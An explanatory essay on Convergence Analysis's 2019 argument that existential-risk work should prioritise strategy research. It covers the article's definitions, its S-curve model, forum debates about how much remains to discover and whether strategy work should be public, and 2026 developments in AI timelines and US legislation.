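# "A case for strategy research": Convergence Analysis's 2019 argument about existential risk

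## What does the article mean by strategy research?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People who want to reduce such risks can do technical research, advise governments, campaign in public or train more researchers, but they often cannot tell which helps most, or whether some do harm. In 2019 Siebe Rozendal, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson argued in *A case for strategy research: what it is and why we need more of it* that the field should give higher priority to answering these questions, and they called this work strategy research. The article appeared on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it), and on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in risk from AI.

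All three were then working with Convergence Analysis, which began in 2017 as a research collaboration between Kristoffersson and Shovelain (Kristoffersson and Cheng, *Announcing Convergence Analysis*, 2024). Rozendal wrote the text as a research assistant, Shovelain provided many of the ideas, and Kristoffersson did much of the editing. They also meant the article to explain why Convergence existed, and they promised more strategic analyses. They were working with a strategy organization while advising donors to fund more of them, which is a reason to examine their definition closely but not to dismiss their advice.

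"A case for strategy research" starts from a passage in *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI that far surpasses human intelligence. Bostrom argued that strategic analysis has especially high expected value when people are deeply uncertain about the central facts of their situation, and added that "for many key parameters, we are radically uncertain even about their sign". The sign of a parameter is the direction of its effect. Suppose someone knows that faster economic growth lowers existential risk, but not by how much. They can push for growth and at worst misjudge the size of the benefit. If they didn't know the sign, pushing for growth might increase the risk. Bostrom was writing about AI, but Rozendal and colleagues extend his remark to existential risks in general, and they think that other concerns of effective altruism, such as animal welfare, also need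 strategy research.

### From values to action

"A case for strategy research" describes three levels at which people can work out what to do, which differ in how directly they bear on action. Together they form what the article calls the spine of research in effective altruism.

Values research, the least direct level, is roughly ethics. It concerns what to value and produces a high-level goal. Someone who accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a top moral priority, might arrive at the goal of minimizing existential risk. Someone who cares about humans and animals in the near term might arrive at the goal of minimizing the total suffering of farm animals. Neither goal follows automatically. "A case for strategy research" mentions Nick Beckstead's alternative for longtermists, which is to make the path-dependent aspects of the far future go as well as possible,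 and acknowledges that the farm-animal goal leaves out animals that don't live on farms. People can also share a goal without agreeing on ethics. For example, supporters of quite different causes can all want an effective altruism community that is healthy and full of capable people.

Strategy research is research into how best to achieve the high-level goal. It produces a set of strategic goals within a strategic plan, such as a plan for dividing resources among existential risks according to how large each risk is and how soon it might strike. Tactics research is then about how to execute part of that plan. Implementation comes last and includes activities as varied as trying to change the minds of important people, building research capacity, and doing more research.

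One example covers every level of the spine. Values research yields the goal of minimizing existential risk. A strategic plan for that goal might include the subgoal of reducing the competitive dynamics around human-level AI. A tactics researcher would then ask how to foster trust and cooperation between the US and Chinese governments on AI development, and advisers or diplomats might act on the answer. At each level down, the questions get narrower and the answers easier to use. A finding about how existential risk divides among its causes matters to everyone in the field, but nobody can act on it immediately, whereas a finding about trust between the two governments is relevant to far fewer people, who can use it.

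The example leaves out the strategy research itself. "A case for strategy research" introduces the subgoal about competition with the word "say" and does not give the reasoning that would justify it. To justify the subgoal, someone would have to estimate how much of the total risk comes from AI, determine whether competition between developers raises that risk, and show that reducing competition does more good than the other things the same people could do.

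Rozendal and colleagues argue that without such reasoning, people who do tactics research or implement plans rely on implicit models, the unexamined assumptions behind their choices. Their example is the rule that when something seems important, one should try to persuade influential people of it, which can do harm. Implicit models are often wrong in a young field, because few people have thought hard about them and there has not yet been a chance to correct them through experience.

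### Informing and improvement research

Two further classes of research feed every level of the spine. One of them, informing research, is mostly about what the world is like. "A case for strategy research" counts the accumulated results of science as a vast store of it, and uses the example of a better method of gene writing to show how informing research depends on strategy. Someone who learns of the method without any strategic understanding has no idea how it should affect their actions, while someone with more strategic clarity can see which important quantities it might change, what could follow, and how best to react.

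Improvement research makes other research better. A researcher might identify considerations that others have missed, fix a method, or borrow a useful model from economics, mathematics or computer science. In ethics, for instance, a researcher could study how much weight moral philosophers should give to intuitions.

The classes overlap, as the authors acknowledge. For example, a study of how to build prudent national AI policies can both inform high-level strategy and answer a tactical question.

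### The definition and its two readings

Based on this scheme, the article defines strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal". The definition is meant to be simple, as imprecise as the concept itself, and consistent with how people already used the term. For example, Ryan Carey's *Approaches to strategic disagreement* (2017) said that effective altruists should do more strategy research.

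The phrase "high-level" appears twice in the definition, which gives no separate test for it. Its meaning comes from the spine, where values research is top-level, research on how to achieve a tactical goal is low-level, and strategy research lies between them. The levels indicate distance from action, not quality or importance.

A strategy researcher has to understand which parts of the world matter for planning, what consequences follow from which actions, how to combine actions into plans, and how to choose between plans. Much of this is informing research. For example, a model of how spending should respond to risk levels and timelines is of little use until somebody estimates those levels and timelines. This raises the question of whether making the estimates counts as strategy research.

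In a footnote, the authors said they preferred a "broad" definition of strategy research, which includes work on important informing or improvement issues for strategy. A "narrow" definition would include only pure questions of strategy construction. They saw tradeoffs between the two definitions, hoped to explain them in later work, and listed the issue among the article's gaps.

A follow-up, *Four components of strategy research* (Aird, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020), partly clarifies the term. It divides strategy research into mapping the space of possible interventions and consequences, constructing strategies, modelling what each strategy would cause, and prioritizing between strategies. Its example of construction is a biosecurity strategy that combines funding doctorates, recruiting senior researchers and connecting experts with policymakers. Together these may achieve more than the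 sum of the separate efforts, and their order matters too. Construction fits the narrow definition of strategy research, and prioritization probably does. Mapping and modelling look much more like informing research, since one of the mapping questions is what the possible risk factors for existential catastrophe are. Under the narrow definition, strategy researchers would therefore have to get the results of mapping and modelling from others.

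The broad definition has the opposite problem, because it includes a great deal. A survey of when experts expect human-level AI, a history of near-misses with nuclear weapons and a paper on how to combine forecasts all bear on plans to reduce existential risk, so each could qualify if its author had such a plan in mind. The same study of gene writing might count only as informing research in a biology department but as strategy research at Convergence. The definition excludes ethics and work on how to execute one part of a plan. Otherwise, the boundary depends on the researcher's purpose, which a donor will struggle to use as a test because almost any applicant can describe a suitable purpose.

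On the broad definition, strategy research includes a good part of informing research, so a call for more of the first cannot be a call for less of the second. The article's main claim is therefore meaningful only as a comparison of strategy research with values research and tactics research. The model of research priorities in "A case for strategy research" fits this reading, since it assumes that work at every level of the spine also involves informing and improvement research.

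### Neighbouring terms

Effective altruists already used the terms cause prioritization, prioritization research and global priorities research for similar work. Each organization used them a little differently, but all three roughly meant deciding between causes or between options within a cause. Rozendal and colleagues find that prioritization between causes overlaps with values research, although the people who do it often don't address the deeper questions of ethics. Prioritization within a cause overlaps with strategy research. How a question is classified therefore depends on what counts as a cause. Rozendal and colleagues treat existential risk reduction as a single cause, so they consider how to divide money between AI and pandemics a strategy question. A donor who regards those as two causes would call it cause prioritization.

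The term "macrostrategy" was used mostly at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. It seemed to mean the search for crucial considerations, which are ideas or facts that would radically change the expected value of pursuing a high-level aim, such as faster economic progress or less funding for research on artificial general intelligence. That would make it the most high-level part of strategy research. But the institute also classed its paper on the unilateralist's curse as macrostrategy. The curse is that an initiative tends to go ahead more often than is optimal when several well-meaning agents each decide alone whether to launch it. Rozendal and colleagues regard the curse as a strategic consideration for several existential risks but doubt that it is a crucial one.

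"A case for strategy research" defines AI strategy as strategy research about existential risk from AI. It suggests more tentatively that AI policy may correspond to tactics research on AI risk, and that AI governance may cover both AI strategy and AI policy. It advises against the phrase "AI tactics research", which could sound military.

Later usage supports their hesitation. Maas's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) collects some definitions that treat AI governance as the study of norms, policies and institutions, and others that treat it as the norms, policies and institutions themselves. The same collection mainly presents AI policy as a set of concrete measures, from codes of conduct to legislation, whereas Rozendal and colleagues treat it as a kind of research. Even the boundary between strategy and tactics has shifted. Clarke's *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (2022)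 assigns the choice of high-level goals to strategy research and the plans to tactics research.

Charity evaluation is mostly tactical. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, does strategy research when it identifies its priority programs. "A case for strategy research" would class its evaluations of particular charities as tactics research, or research that informs tactics. The article's definition of strategy research does not mention existential risk and applies to any high-level goal, including GiveWell's, which concerns people alive now.

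### Traffic in both directions

In the article's research spine, ethics informs strategy, and strategy informs tactics. Max, a commenter on the EA Forum, thought Rozendal and colleagues underestimated how much the levels ought to inform one another. They do write that later insights may raise new questions at higher levels, and that some experimental tactics research might reduce strategic uncertainty. Max considered these remarks very important and would have given them more prominence.

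Kristoffersson agreed that the spine "glosses over a lot of the important dynamics". Rozendal replied that they had drawn it as a one-way process for clarity and that the real process was very iterative. By January 2020 the idea was part of the follow-up, in which Aird and colleagues describe tactics research as the same four components at a more concrete level. They point out that every intervention breaks down into smaller steps, so one should expect fuzzy boundaries and feedback loops between strategy and tactics.

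The spine makes better sense as an order of justification, in which each plan has to serve the goal above it, than as a timetable for research, because findings about tactics can change the strategy. Suppose tactics researchers found that the US and Chinese governments would not trust each other on AI under any terms. The subgoal of reducing competition might then drop out of the strategic plan, or survive only in another form, such as agreements between companies. A strategist who hadn't studied this would be relying on an implicit model of what governments will accept. "A case for strategy research" criticizes people who skip strategy for the same reliance on implicit models.

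Kristoffersson accepted much of this. He thought that useful strategy research needed some tactics and data, but that a fairly small amount of both would be enough to ground it. He also thought that deciding which tactics and data mattered was itself a strategic question.

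## Why does the article put strategy research ahead of other work?

Even if research at every level feeds the others, donors and researchers still have to decide where the next grant or year of work should go. In existential risk, Rozendal and colleagues would put it into strategy research. Their claim is about this marginal effort, and they don't want everyone to switch. They think moral philosophers should keep doing moral philosophy, partly because specialists may already be where they are most useful. They also want some people to do tactics research or even carry out plans, since a tactical insight may suit many strategies, and a field with some practice in tactics can respond faster once a strategy arrives.

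### The argument from strategic uncertainty

The argument depends on four premises: the goal is stable, the way to reach it is unclear, research can make the way clearer with a reasonable amount of resources, and acting before then can do lasting harm.

Rozendal and colleagues think strategy research makes most sense once a community knows roughly what it wants and further reflection is unlikely to change that much. They more or less assume that this is already the case. The assumption seems fair for extinction, which people with very different ethics want to prevent. It is weaker for the other half of existential risk, the loss of humanity's potential, because what counts as potential depends on one's values. Two people could cooperate on pandemics and still disagree about whether a peaceful world that never changed again would be a catastrophe.

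They call the unclear state strategic uncertainty: people don't know which actions are valuable, which are insignificant and which are harmful. To judge how uncertain the field is, they describe the opposite state, strategic clarity, by six marks. People with strategic clarity would know:

- who the relevant actors are
- which actions they could take
- how the future might develop after those actions
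- which sequences of actions make good plans
- how to rank the plans
- that they have overlooked nothing important

In 2019 Rozendal and colleagues judged that people working on existential risk had only a basic understanding of each mark of strategic clarity. As evidence, they cited agreement from Bostrom in *Superintelligence* and Carrick Flynn in a post on AI strategy, but didn't go through the list item by item. A LessWrong reader asked whether they had found any domain that does have strategic clarity. The question is a good one because nobody can confirm the last mark, since people can't list what they have overlooked. Most fields probably lack several of the marks, including some fields where more strategy research would be a waste. The list can show what would make a field's strategy clearer, but lacking some of the marks doesn't by itself justify spending money to gain them.

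The case for putting strategy research first depends on what it can find. Rozendal and colleagues point to two past discoveries that changed the field's priorities, the separate realizations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. They also list open questions, such as how risk is distributed among its possible causes, when AI might take off, and how likely civilization is to recover after a collapse. An answer is valuable only if it would change what people do. For example, if civilization would almost certainly recover, preventing a collapse matters much less for the long run than preventing extinction, and more money should go to preventing extinction. Rozendal and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict which projects will succeed, and some of their readers doubted that many such discoveries remained.

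The last premise is about harm. If people approach the wrong policymakers, or the right ones in the wrong way, governments may become less willing to take existential risk seriously, and that could be hard to undo. Rozendal and colleagues consider strategy research safer, although it has dangers of its own. Its recommendations are less likely to be wrong because they are general, and there are more chances to catch a mistake before they are implemented. Strategy researchers can also change course as they learn, and may conclude that they should stop.

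### Interacting with the world and changing it

Rozendal and colleagues originally stated the premise about harm too broadly. They wrote that strategic uncertainty reduces the net value of the information people gain by "interacting" with their environment. They acknowledged that interaction teaches things that outside observers can't learn, such as how receptive policymakers are, but thought the risk of harm offset some of that value.

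Max, the EA Forum commenter who wanted more exchange between strategy and tactics, objected that this was true only of some kinds of interaction. Someone can study past cases, interview government staff or take a government job to learn how government operates, without recommending anything. He thought this was safe and very informative. Rozendal agreed and replied that the article should have said "affecting" or "changing". He said that being part of a system and observing it from inside could be very valuable and didn't seem very risky as long as nobody tried to make big changes.

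With the correction, the premise still counts against large, hurried interventions, but it no longer gives a reason to prefer a strategist at a desk to an observer in a ministry. The observer's work would usually be classed as informing research, though it can also count as strategy research under the broad definition. The correction therefore also affects what a donor should fund, because a year of interviews with officials may do as much for strategic clarity as a year of model-building.

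### What is it worth to know the sign first?

The article contains no calculation, but a simple one with invented numbers shows how its premises fit together. Suppose a campaign for a new law has a 0.6 probability of doing 10 units of good and a 0.4 probability of doing 8 units of harm. Campaigning now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 units. If the campaigners knew beforehand whether it would do good or harm, they would campaign only in the good case, which raises the expected value to 0.6 × 10 = 6. If a study that reveals this takes resources worth 1 unit, studying first has an expected value of 5.

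The difference between 6 and 2.8 is the value of information, which is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if people learn something before making it. Here all of it comes from avoided harm (0.4 × 8 = 3.2). If the bad outcome did only 2 units of harm, the study would add 0.8 and take away 1, so it would be better to campaign at once. At 15 units of harm, campaigning without the study would be worth nothing on average. Bostrom's remark about the sign of key parameters matters so much to the argument because a study that reveals only the size of a benefit is worth nothing unless its result might change what people do.

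Delay weakens the case for the study. Let q be the probability that the chance to act disappears during the study. Studying first is then worth 6(1 − q) − 1, which falls below 2.8, the value of acting now, once q exceeds about 37%. If the study has only a 50% chance of finding the sign, and people act on their original guess if it fails, the 6 becomes 4.4, the average of 6 and 2.8. Acting now is then better once q exceeds about 14%. People who favour research first therefore need to believe that the research will probably work and that the opportunity will probably last.

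A small trial might be better than either option. Suppose the campaigners start at a tenth of the planned size and expand only if the result shows that the campaign helps. The harm in the bad case falls from 8 to 0.8, and the plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 5.68, more than the study. This works only if the harm shrinks with the size of the trial. If one clumsy meeting is enough to turn a minister against the whole subject, the trial is worth 2.8, the same as the full campaign. Rozendal and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, advising people in AI policy to concentrate on near- and medium-term policies. Such work still teaches something, though less, and the risk of long-term harm is much lower.

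### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues think it is too simple to say that a community should finish ethics, then strategy, then tactics, and only then act, though the premises might suggest this. They propose a model in which the cumulative value of research at each level follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, and finally leveling off.

Two things slow progress in the early phase. First, while the level above is unsettled, researchers spend much of their effort on questions that turn out not to matter. For example, someone might plan in detail for a goal that the community later drops. Second, the field has no established methods, and its problems are vague and hard to separate. Better ethics won't fix this second difficulty, because strategy researchers have to clarify the concepts and identify the central questions themselves, which is slow.

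In the middle phase, answers from the level above have narrowed the range of relevant questions, so more projects produce something useful. Each success also tends to raise several new questions worth pursuing, so Rozendal and colleagues expect exponential growth. The late phase begins when researchers have answered the big questions or found them intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, need information nobody has yet, or belong to a lower level. By then the lower level has passed its own early phase, so additional effort does more good there.

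Convergence Analysis derives a rule of thumb from this, to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information", and believes that strategy research is currently that level. Among people who already accept the goal of reducing existential risk, new work in ethics will probably yield only minor considerations, whereas a new finding about strategy could redirect a lot of money. The rule's wording is a little awkward, because the highest level and the most sensitive level can differ. It probably means starting at the top and moving down to the first level where new findings still change a great deal. The article doesn't explain how to estimate the sensitivity of each level, which is necessary to apply the rule.

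Rozendal and colleagues conclude that strategy research is highly valuable because the field is immature. A more serious difficulty is that an extra unit of effort adds little in the early phase of an S-curve. Suppose that strategy research follows a logistic curve, a standard S-curve, and has produced about 5 of a total value of 100 so far. The next six equal steps of effort then add roughly 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7, so the first step, taken while the field is immature, adds no more than the last, taken when the field is nearly exhausted.

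The model also implies that strategy research overtakes ethics only after its own early phase. But the field seems to be in that phase still, since Rozendal and colleagues call it new, note that it has few established researchers, and advise donors to expect many projects to fail.

The best reply is that the field can't reach the steep part of the curve without taking the early steps first. If it is going to take two more steps anyway before it has to act, an extra step today moves its final position from 27 to 50, a gain of 23 rather than 7. On this view, a donor should look at the slope at the point the field will have reached when people need its answers. With this reply the argument holds, but only if there is enough time for the later steps. If there is time for only one step, that step adds 7.

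Another solution would be to replace the S-curve with a curve that is steep from the start, as in a field full of easy discoveries. Rozendal mentioned this possibility when he tried to explain why Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, advised newcomers to get a feel for the research landscape rather than hunt for the single most important problem. Rozendal guessed that Dafoe had two reasons: newcomers learn sooner whether they are good at the work, and where they start matters less when there are many easy discoveries to make. The field's immaturity would then be a direct reason to invest in it, but Rozendal and colleagues would be wrong to describe its beginning as slow and tangled.

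"A case for strategy research" offers no data that could decide between the shapes. It doesn't compare existential risk with a field that has already gone through the phases, or give a way to tell which phase a field is in. Yet it uses the model to answer a common complaint, that effective altruists spend too much time on research and too little on action. It replies that the community seems to be moving at the appropriate speed and will act more as it gains clarity. Without a way to tell which phase the community is in, someone could give the same answer in any year.

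### Three open conditions

Rozendal and colleagues name three considerations that could weaken their claim: how much time remains, whether strategic insights will influence what anyone does, and whether others are about to make moves that are hard to reverse. They say a proper analysis of these is beyond the article's scope.

#### Time

Strategy research takes time to produce benefits, so the more likely someone thinks it is that an existentially risky event, such as the invention of human-level AI, will happen soon, the more reason they have to act on their current best guess. In 2019 Rozendal and colleagues were very uncertain about when such events would happen and were reluctant to act as if time were short. They thought that hurried measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often had serious drawbacks or did damage in the long run. They also thought that many promising strategies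 could work only over the medium or long term, and that these probably had high expected value even allowing for the chance that time would run out.

That discount should be larger in late 2026. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff spend eleven weeks inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and that they guessed AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders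 can't fully check the conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, discussed what it could mean in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). If faster AI research produces AI that speeds up research further, Cotra wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This extrapolates from one company over one year, and there is also evidence against it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes tests in which METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. Developers find it harder to train models for such work because no program can check the answers.

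This weakness suggests that AI may take longer to automate its own development than the extrapolation implies. But it may also mean that strategists get less help from AI than the engineers whose products they are trying to plan for, because nobody can automatically check the answers that strategy research produces.

Overall, the evidence on time favours acting on current best guesses, at least for risk from AI, and it weighs most against long projects. In the invented example, a two-year study that is certain to show whether an action helps or harms is worse than acting immediately once the yearly chance of losing the opportunity exceeds about 20%. For a six-month study, the threshold is about 60%.

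#### Influence

Information has value only if it eventually affects the world. Rozendal and colleagues accept that the field may already have enough usable strategic knowledge and too few people who are willing and able to act on it. Money would then do more good if spent on lobbying influential people or on giving more influence to people likely to decide well. Influence can take decades to build, which could also be a reason to start building it early. They found it hard to judge how likely insights were to reach anyone. In the invented example, a perfect study that decision-makers ignore half the time is worth as much as a study that fails half the time, so being ignored that often also lowers the limit on delay from 37% to 14%.

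#### Hard-to-reverse moves

Rozendal and colleagues thought that other people sometimes force a decision, for example by adopting premature national AI policies that could narrow the strategies available later. If nobody could persuade the decision-makers to wait, it might be right to step in and limit the damage, even though it would have been better had no one acted early. They believed that some hard-to-reverse actions were already under way, but that only some people could do anything useful about them.

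American legislation in 2026 fits this description. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a draft called the Great American AI Act included a clause overriding, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, published that July, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged it net-negative as written because it overrode so much state law. He wanted Congress to fix it. If Bullock was right, people who helped pass the draft unchanged would have done more harm than good, even though it was better than any earlier proposal.

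By December the options had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three federal proposals, none of which would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal body limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Emergency powers to halt development would apply almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait at the current pace.

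These bills are also a reason to act, though a weaker one than the evidence on time. Anyone who wants to influence the texts must do so while Congress is still writing them, and the long delay before most of the SAFE AI Act would apply is a reason to press for earlier dates. But the proposals leave more options open than the earlier draft did, so there is less damage to limit. They also create demand for research. If the SAFE AI Act passed, officials would need to know whether slowing AI development reduces the total risk, which is a strategic question, and how to measure the growth of capabilities, which is mostly a tactical one. They could use answers that arrived within the 18 months.

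## Can strategy research find anything new, and should it be public?

Rozendal and colleagues mainly recommend expanding the field of existential risk strategy. They ask current existential risk researchers to consider how their topic fits into the larger picture, and to write up their strategic ideas even when these fall short of academic standards. They also want research organizations to encourage staff to write up such ideas, because they believe most researchers have implicit models that others could improve if they could read them. They suggest that newcomers can find out whether the work suits them by taking an internship or sharing a simple model of a strategic topic, and that people with operations skills can support existing groups or start new ones.

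The riskiest advice in "A case for strategy research" is that donors should use hits-based giving to fund new strategy organizations and more strategy research at existing ones. Donors who give this way accept that many grants will fail, expecting a few big successes to make up for them. A LessWrong reader went further, arguing that a fund with $10 billion has to spend $500 million to $1 billion a year just to stop growing, so it should put a million here and there into projects that most people think are crazy. Another reader replied that this makes sense only if the average project does good. The reply matters because bad strategy research, if people believe it, can do far more damage than wasting the grant, whereas an investor in startups can lose no more than the stake. Whether donors should follow the advice therefore depends on how much strategists can still discover and how much harm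 they might do.

### How much is left to discover?

Max Daniel, the EA Forum commenter who wanted more exchange between strategy and tactics, strongly agreed that researchers should share their implicit models. But he thought very little useful strategy research could be done without tactics research and data, and that effective altruists had already done most of such research for existential risk. He noted that the Future of Humanity Institute and others had already invested resources in it, and said that if more of this work were still highly valuable, he would have expected to be able to name more specific results from the previous five years.

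Daniel accepted that people thinking at their desks had made some valuable discoveries, for example that existential risk from human activity is much higher than natural risk. He expected the remaining questions to be either intractable or answerable only by someone who knew a particular context well, for instance from inside an organization. He held this view weakly and said he was mostly stating it, not arguing for it.

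Daniel preferred what he called easy wins in informing research. For example, someone could collect fuller data on what goes into AI research and what comes out, since he found even the well-funded AI Index substantially incomplete. Others could interview US officials about how they understand AI, or write an accessible summary of theories about why the Industrial Revolution happened when and where it did. He thought he could list 10 to 100 such projects whose results he would pay significant amounts for. They often required expertise in an existing field or an entrepreneur's initiative, which he wanted effective altruists to value more highly.

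He also expected the work of reducing strategic uncertainty to look more like executives debating their company's strategy than like Newton working out his mechanics, so he was reluctant to call it research. Rozendal replied that the best company strategies draw on a lot of research by employees and consultants, and that the debates raise questions research has to answer. He added that companies can tell from their profits whether a strategy works, while people trying to prevent existential catastrophe have no such signal. This is a fair point against relying on debate, but strategy research lacks that signal too.

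Kristoffersson was more optimistic than Daniel. He argued that research had produced the ideas behind existential risk reduction and that the field needed more work of this type, though it would have to differ "in some important way" to yield new knowledge. He didn't say how. Daniel doubted that outside researchers could usefully study how to divide resources between existential risks in the abstract. Kristoffersson agreed that this could easily waste their time, but he had some hope for narrower questions that would inform the decision. Rozendal was about to spend a summer internship on almost exactly the broader question and hoped the result would change Daniel's mind.

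The institute's short list of results is weaker evidence than Daniel suggests, because its staff may have had unpublished ideas. Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI within the institute, described this situation in a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility* (2018). He blamed the lack of progress on a shortage of time and thought the area very promising because his colleagues had so many ideas that nobody had written up, though as a director he had an obvious reason to say this. One LessWrong reader asked what signs successful private research would produce, saw few, and concluded that either nobody was doing such research or it was failing.

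Daniel has the better case about new crucial considerations. He believed that many more existed but doubted that anyone could find them reliably. A later EA Forum post urging more people to try hard questions about AI similarly noted that no revolutionary crucial consideration had appeared in over a decade, although everyone who had found the original ones was still around. But most of the open questions that Rozendal and colleagues list, such as when AI might take off, are familiar ones, and the answers can improve as evidence arrives even if nobody discovers a new consideration.

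A good deal of evidence about AI has arrived. *We Need Holistic AI Macrostrategy*, a post written after the early success of large language models, argues that high-level questions about AI had been largely intractable but were becoming easier. Forecasting five or ten years ahead is easier than forecasting twenty, and language models gave strategists some idea of what kind of system to plan for. This partly supports Daniel, because data made the questions easier. The answers also remained unstable. The post's author first expected about a year or two between AI without extraordinary abilities and AI, or its owners, controlling the world, but later replaced this estimate with a median of 3.5 years and a 90% range from six months to 15 years.

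Daniel may also be pessimistic partly because of his forecast for AI. In a separate EA Forum note, he put the probability that AI would have effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century at about 20%, which looks much too low in late 2026. Anyone who thinks such AI is unlikely this century will expect less from attempts to plan for it.

Daniel and Kristoffersson agreed on a test. Daniel wrote that Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson accepted, adding that foundational research might need time to produce results. The test is hard to apply, because neither of them said what would count as valuable, and Rozendal and colleagues concede that a project's value is difficult to judge even after it ends. Convergence's next post, on the four components of strategy research, was about method, and a post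 of that kind could be useful without showing that there was anything left to find. One important discovery would count heavily against Daniel's view, but a lack of discoveries might mean only that Convergence was the wrong group to make them.

### Who can do it well?

Dafoe suggests that newcomers get a feel for the research landscape, which Rozendal and colleagues call "a different take" in a footnote to their own advice for researchers. Wei Dai, a LessWrong user who had been writing about AI strategy there, didn't see much difference between the two.

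The full interview largely supports Wei Dai. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris that the highest priority was "disentangling" research, or sorting out a confused set of problems until there is a clear research agenda, but that this is hard to do at scale. He said that anyone who thought they might be good at it should try, and that everyone else could choose a question that suited their background and interests. He named fields with well-defined projects ready to start, such as institutional design, diplomatic history and forecasting. Rozendal had guessed that Dafoe might think fewer people are good at strategy research than at tactics or informing research, and that he wanted to give advice that suited more people.

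In *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017), Dafoe's colleague Carrick Flynn described the skill as even rarer. He had tried disentangling research and failed, and had watched more capable people struggle with it. He thought the only good sign that someone could do it was that they had already done it. He concluded that most people who wanted to work on AI strategy, even extremely talented ones, couldn't contribute directly yet. He advised them to build skills, seek positions of influence, especially in government, and be ready to act once the strategic direction was clear.

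A commenter on Flynn's post doubted that disentangling was the right skill to look for. AI strategy depends on governments and companies, and the commenter thought people learn about such complex organizations from experience. If ten clever effective altruists theorized about the medical establishment, someone with years of experience in it could refute their hypotheses within minutes.

Someone who sometimes passed biosecurity ideas to people in Washington later turned this thought into career advice in an EA Forum post. They told people who want to make the world safer through policy to become experts on "very specific and boring topics", such as liability law or the details of federal procurement. One of the most successful people the author had met in biosecurity began by getting very good at analysing obscure government budgets. The author found that a call for better disease monitoring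 didn't help officials, who needed to know which agency should change which requirement. They also warned of "strategy spirals", in which people spend many hours on strategy with little feedback and no real method, and make no progress. The author argued that someone who studies a narrow topic may reach a dead end but will find out, and that the experience should make them better at strategy later.

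A reader trained as an economist disagreed, citing Michael Webb, who as a doctoral student studied whether new ideas are getting harder to find and later held senior positions in the British government and at DeepMind. The reader thought the real problem was bad strategy research, especially outside institutions that could supply mentors and criticism. The reader also thought economists had an advantage because they could test their work against data or build it on established theory.

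The two agree that strategists need feedback and that strategy research itself provides little. *Good research takes are not sufficient for good strategic takes* adds that, because of this lack of feedback, being good at research is only moderate evidence of being good at strategy. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research*, a careers guide from April 2026, suggests that newcomers spend 10 or 20 hours on a question, write about it, and ask people in the field for comments. Before applying for a strategy job, they might do more concrete research on AI governance or technical safety, where the feedback is better. The guide also says that working independently probably isn't the most effective way to do strategy research in most cases. The short trial is close to what Rozendal and colleagues recommend, but their suggestion that people might start new organizations looks too hasty for anyone without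 such experience.

### Should strategists work in public?

Rozendal and colleagues identify three ways strategy research might do harm. The most serious is through information hazards, which are risks of harm from discovering or spreading true information. Someone who maps possible existential risks may find a new way to cause a catastrophe, and publishing it could inspire malicious or careless people. People with conflicting goals may also frustrate a plan that becomes public. The second is strategic confusion, since bad work can mislead important people and make good work harder to find. The third is wasted money and talent, which they think very likely for a number of projects. They suggest evaluating research organizations to reduce this waste.

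The recommendation to share provisional ideas makes the first two harms more likely. Wei Dai had heard that a fair amount of AI strategy discussion was already happening privately, often in shared documents, at places like the Future of Humanity Institute and OpenAI. He favoured a separate public discussion if hazards and resources allowed. He argued that groups that work in different ways have different biases, and he credited informal online forums with producing Bitcoin and updateless decision theory, a theory of rational choice.

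Rozendal agreed. He thought more strategy research should be public than private, because a wider range of criticism would improve ideas and outsiders could learn enough to contribute. But he said his understanding of information hazards was limited and his view might change drastically.

Another commenter thought public strategy work probably did more harm than good, because good work would run into information hazards and bad work would create confusion. Prudent funders, the commenter argued, therefore wouldn't want to create a separate public discussion. One of the article's authors called this a very strong claim and offered two public works as counterexamples: *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler's report on advanced AI as a collection of services, and the Future of Humanity Institute's paper on the unilateralist's curse. The author thought both had positive expected value. The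 commenter answered that private work can produce good public results, and asked whether any public discussion had led to Drexler's ideas.

This reply concedes that publishing good strategy research can be worthwhile, which gives up part of the original claim. But it also weakens the counterexamples, because they support publishing finished work, whereas Rozendal and colleagues want researchers to post unfinished ideas. Wei Dai's examples fit that recommendation better, though both are technical inventions rather than strategies. When he posted strategic ideas on LessWrong, he got little response from professionals. Someone replied that staff at the institute or OpenAI could already get quick feedback from colleagues. A newcomer who posts a rough model may therefore take on some of the risks of publicity without reaching the readers best able to correct it.

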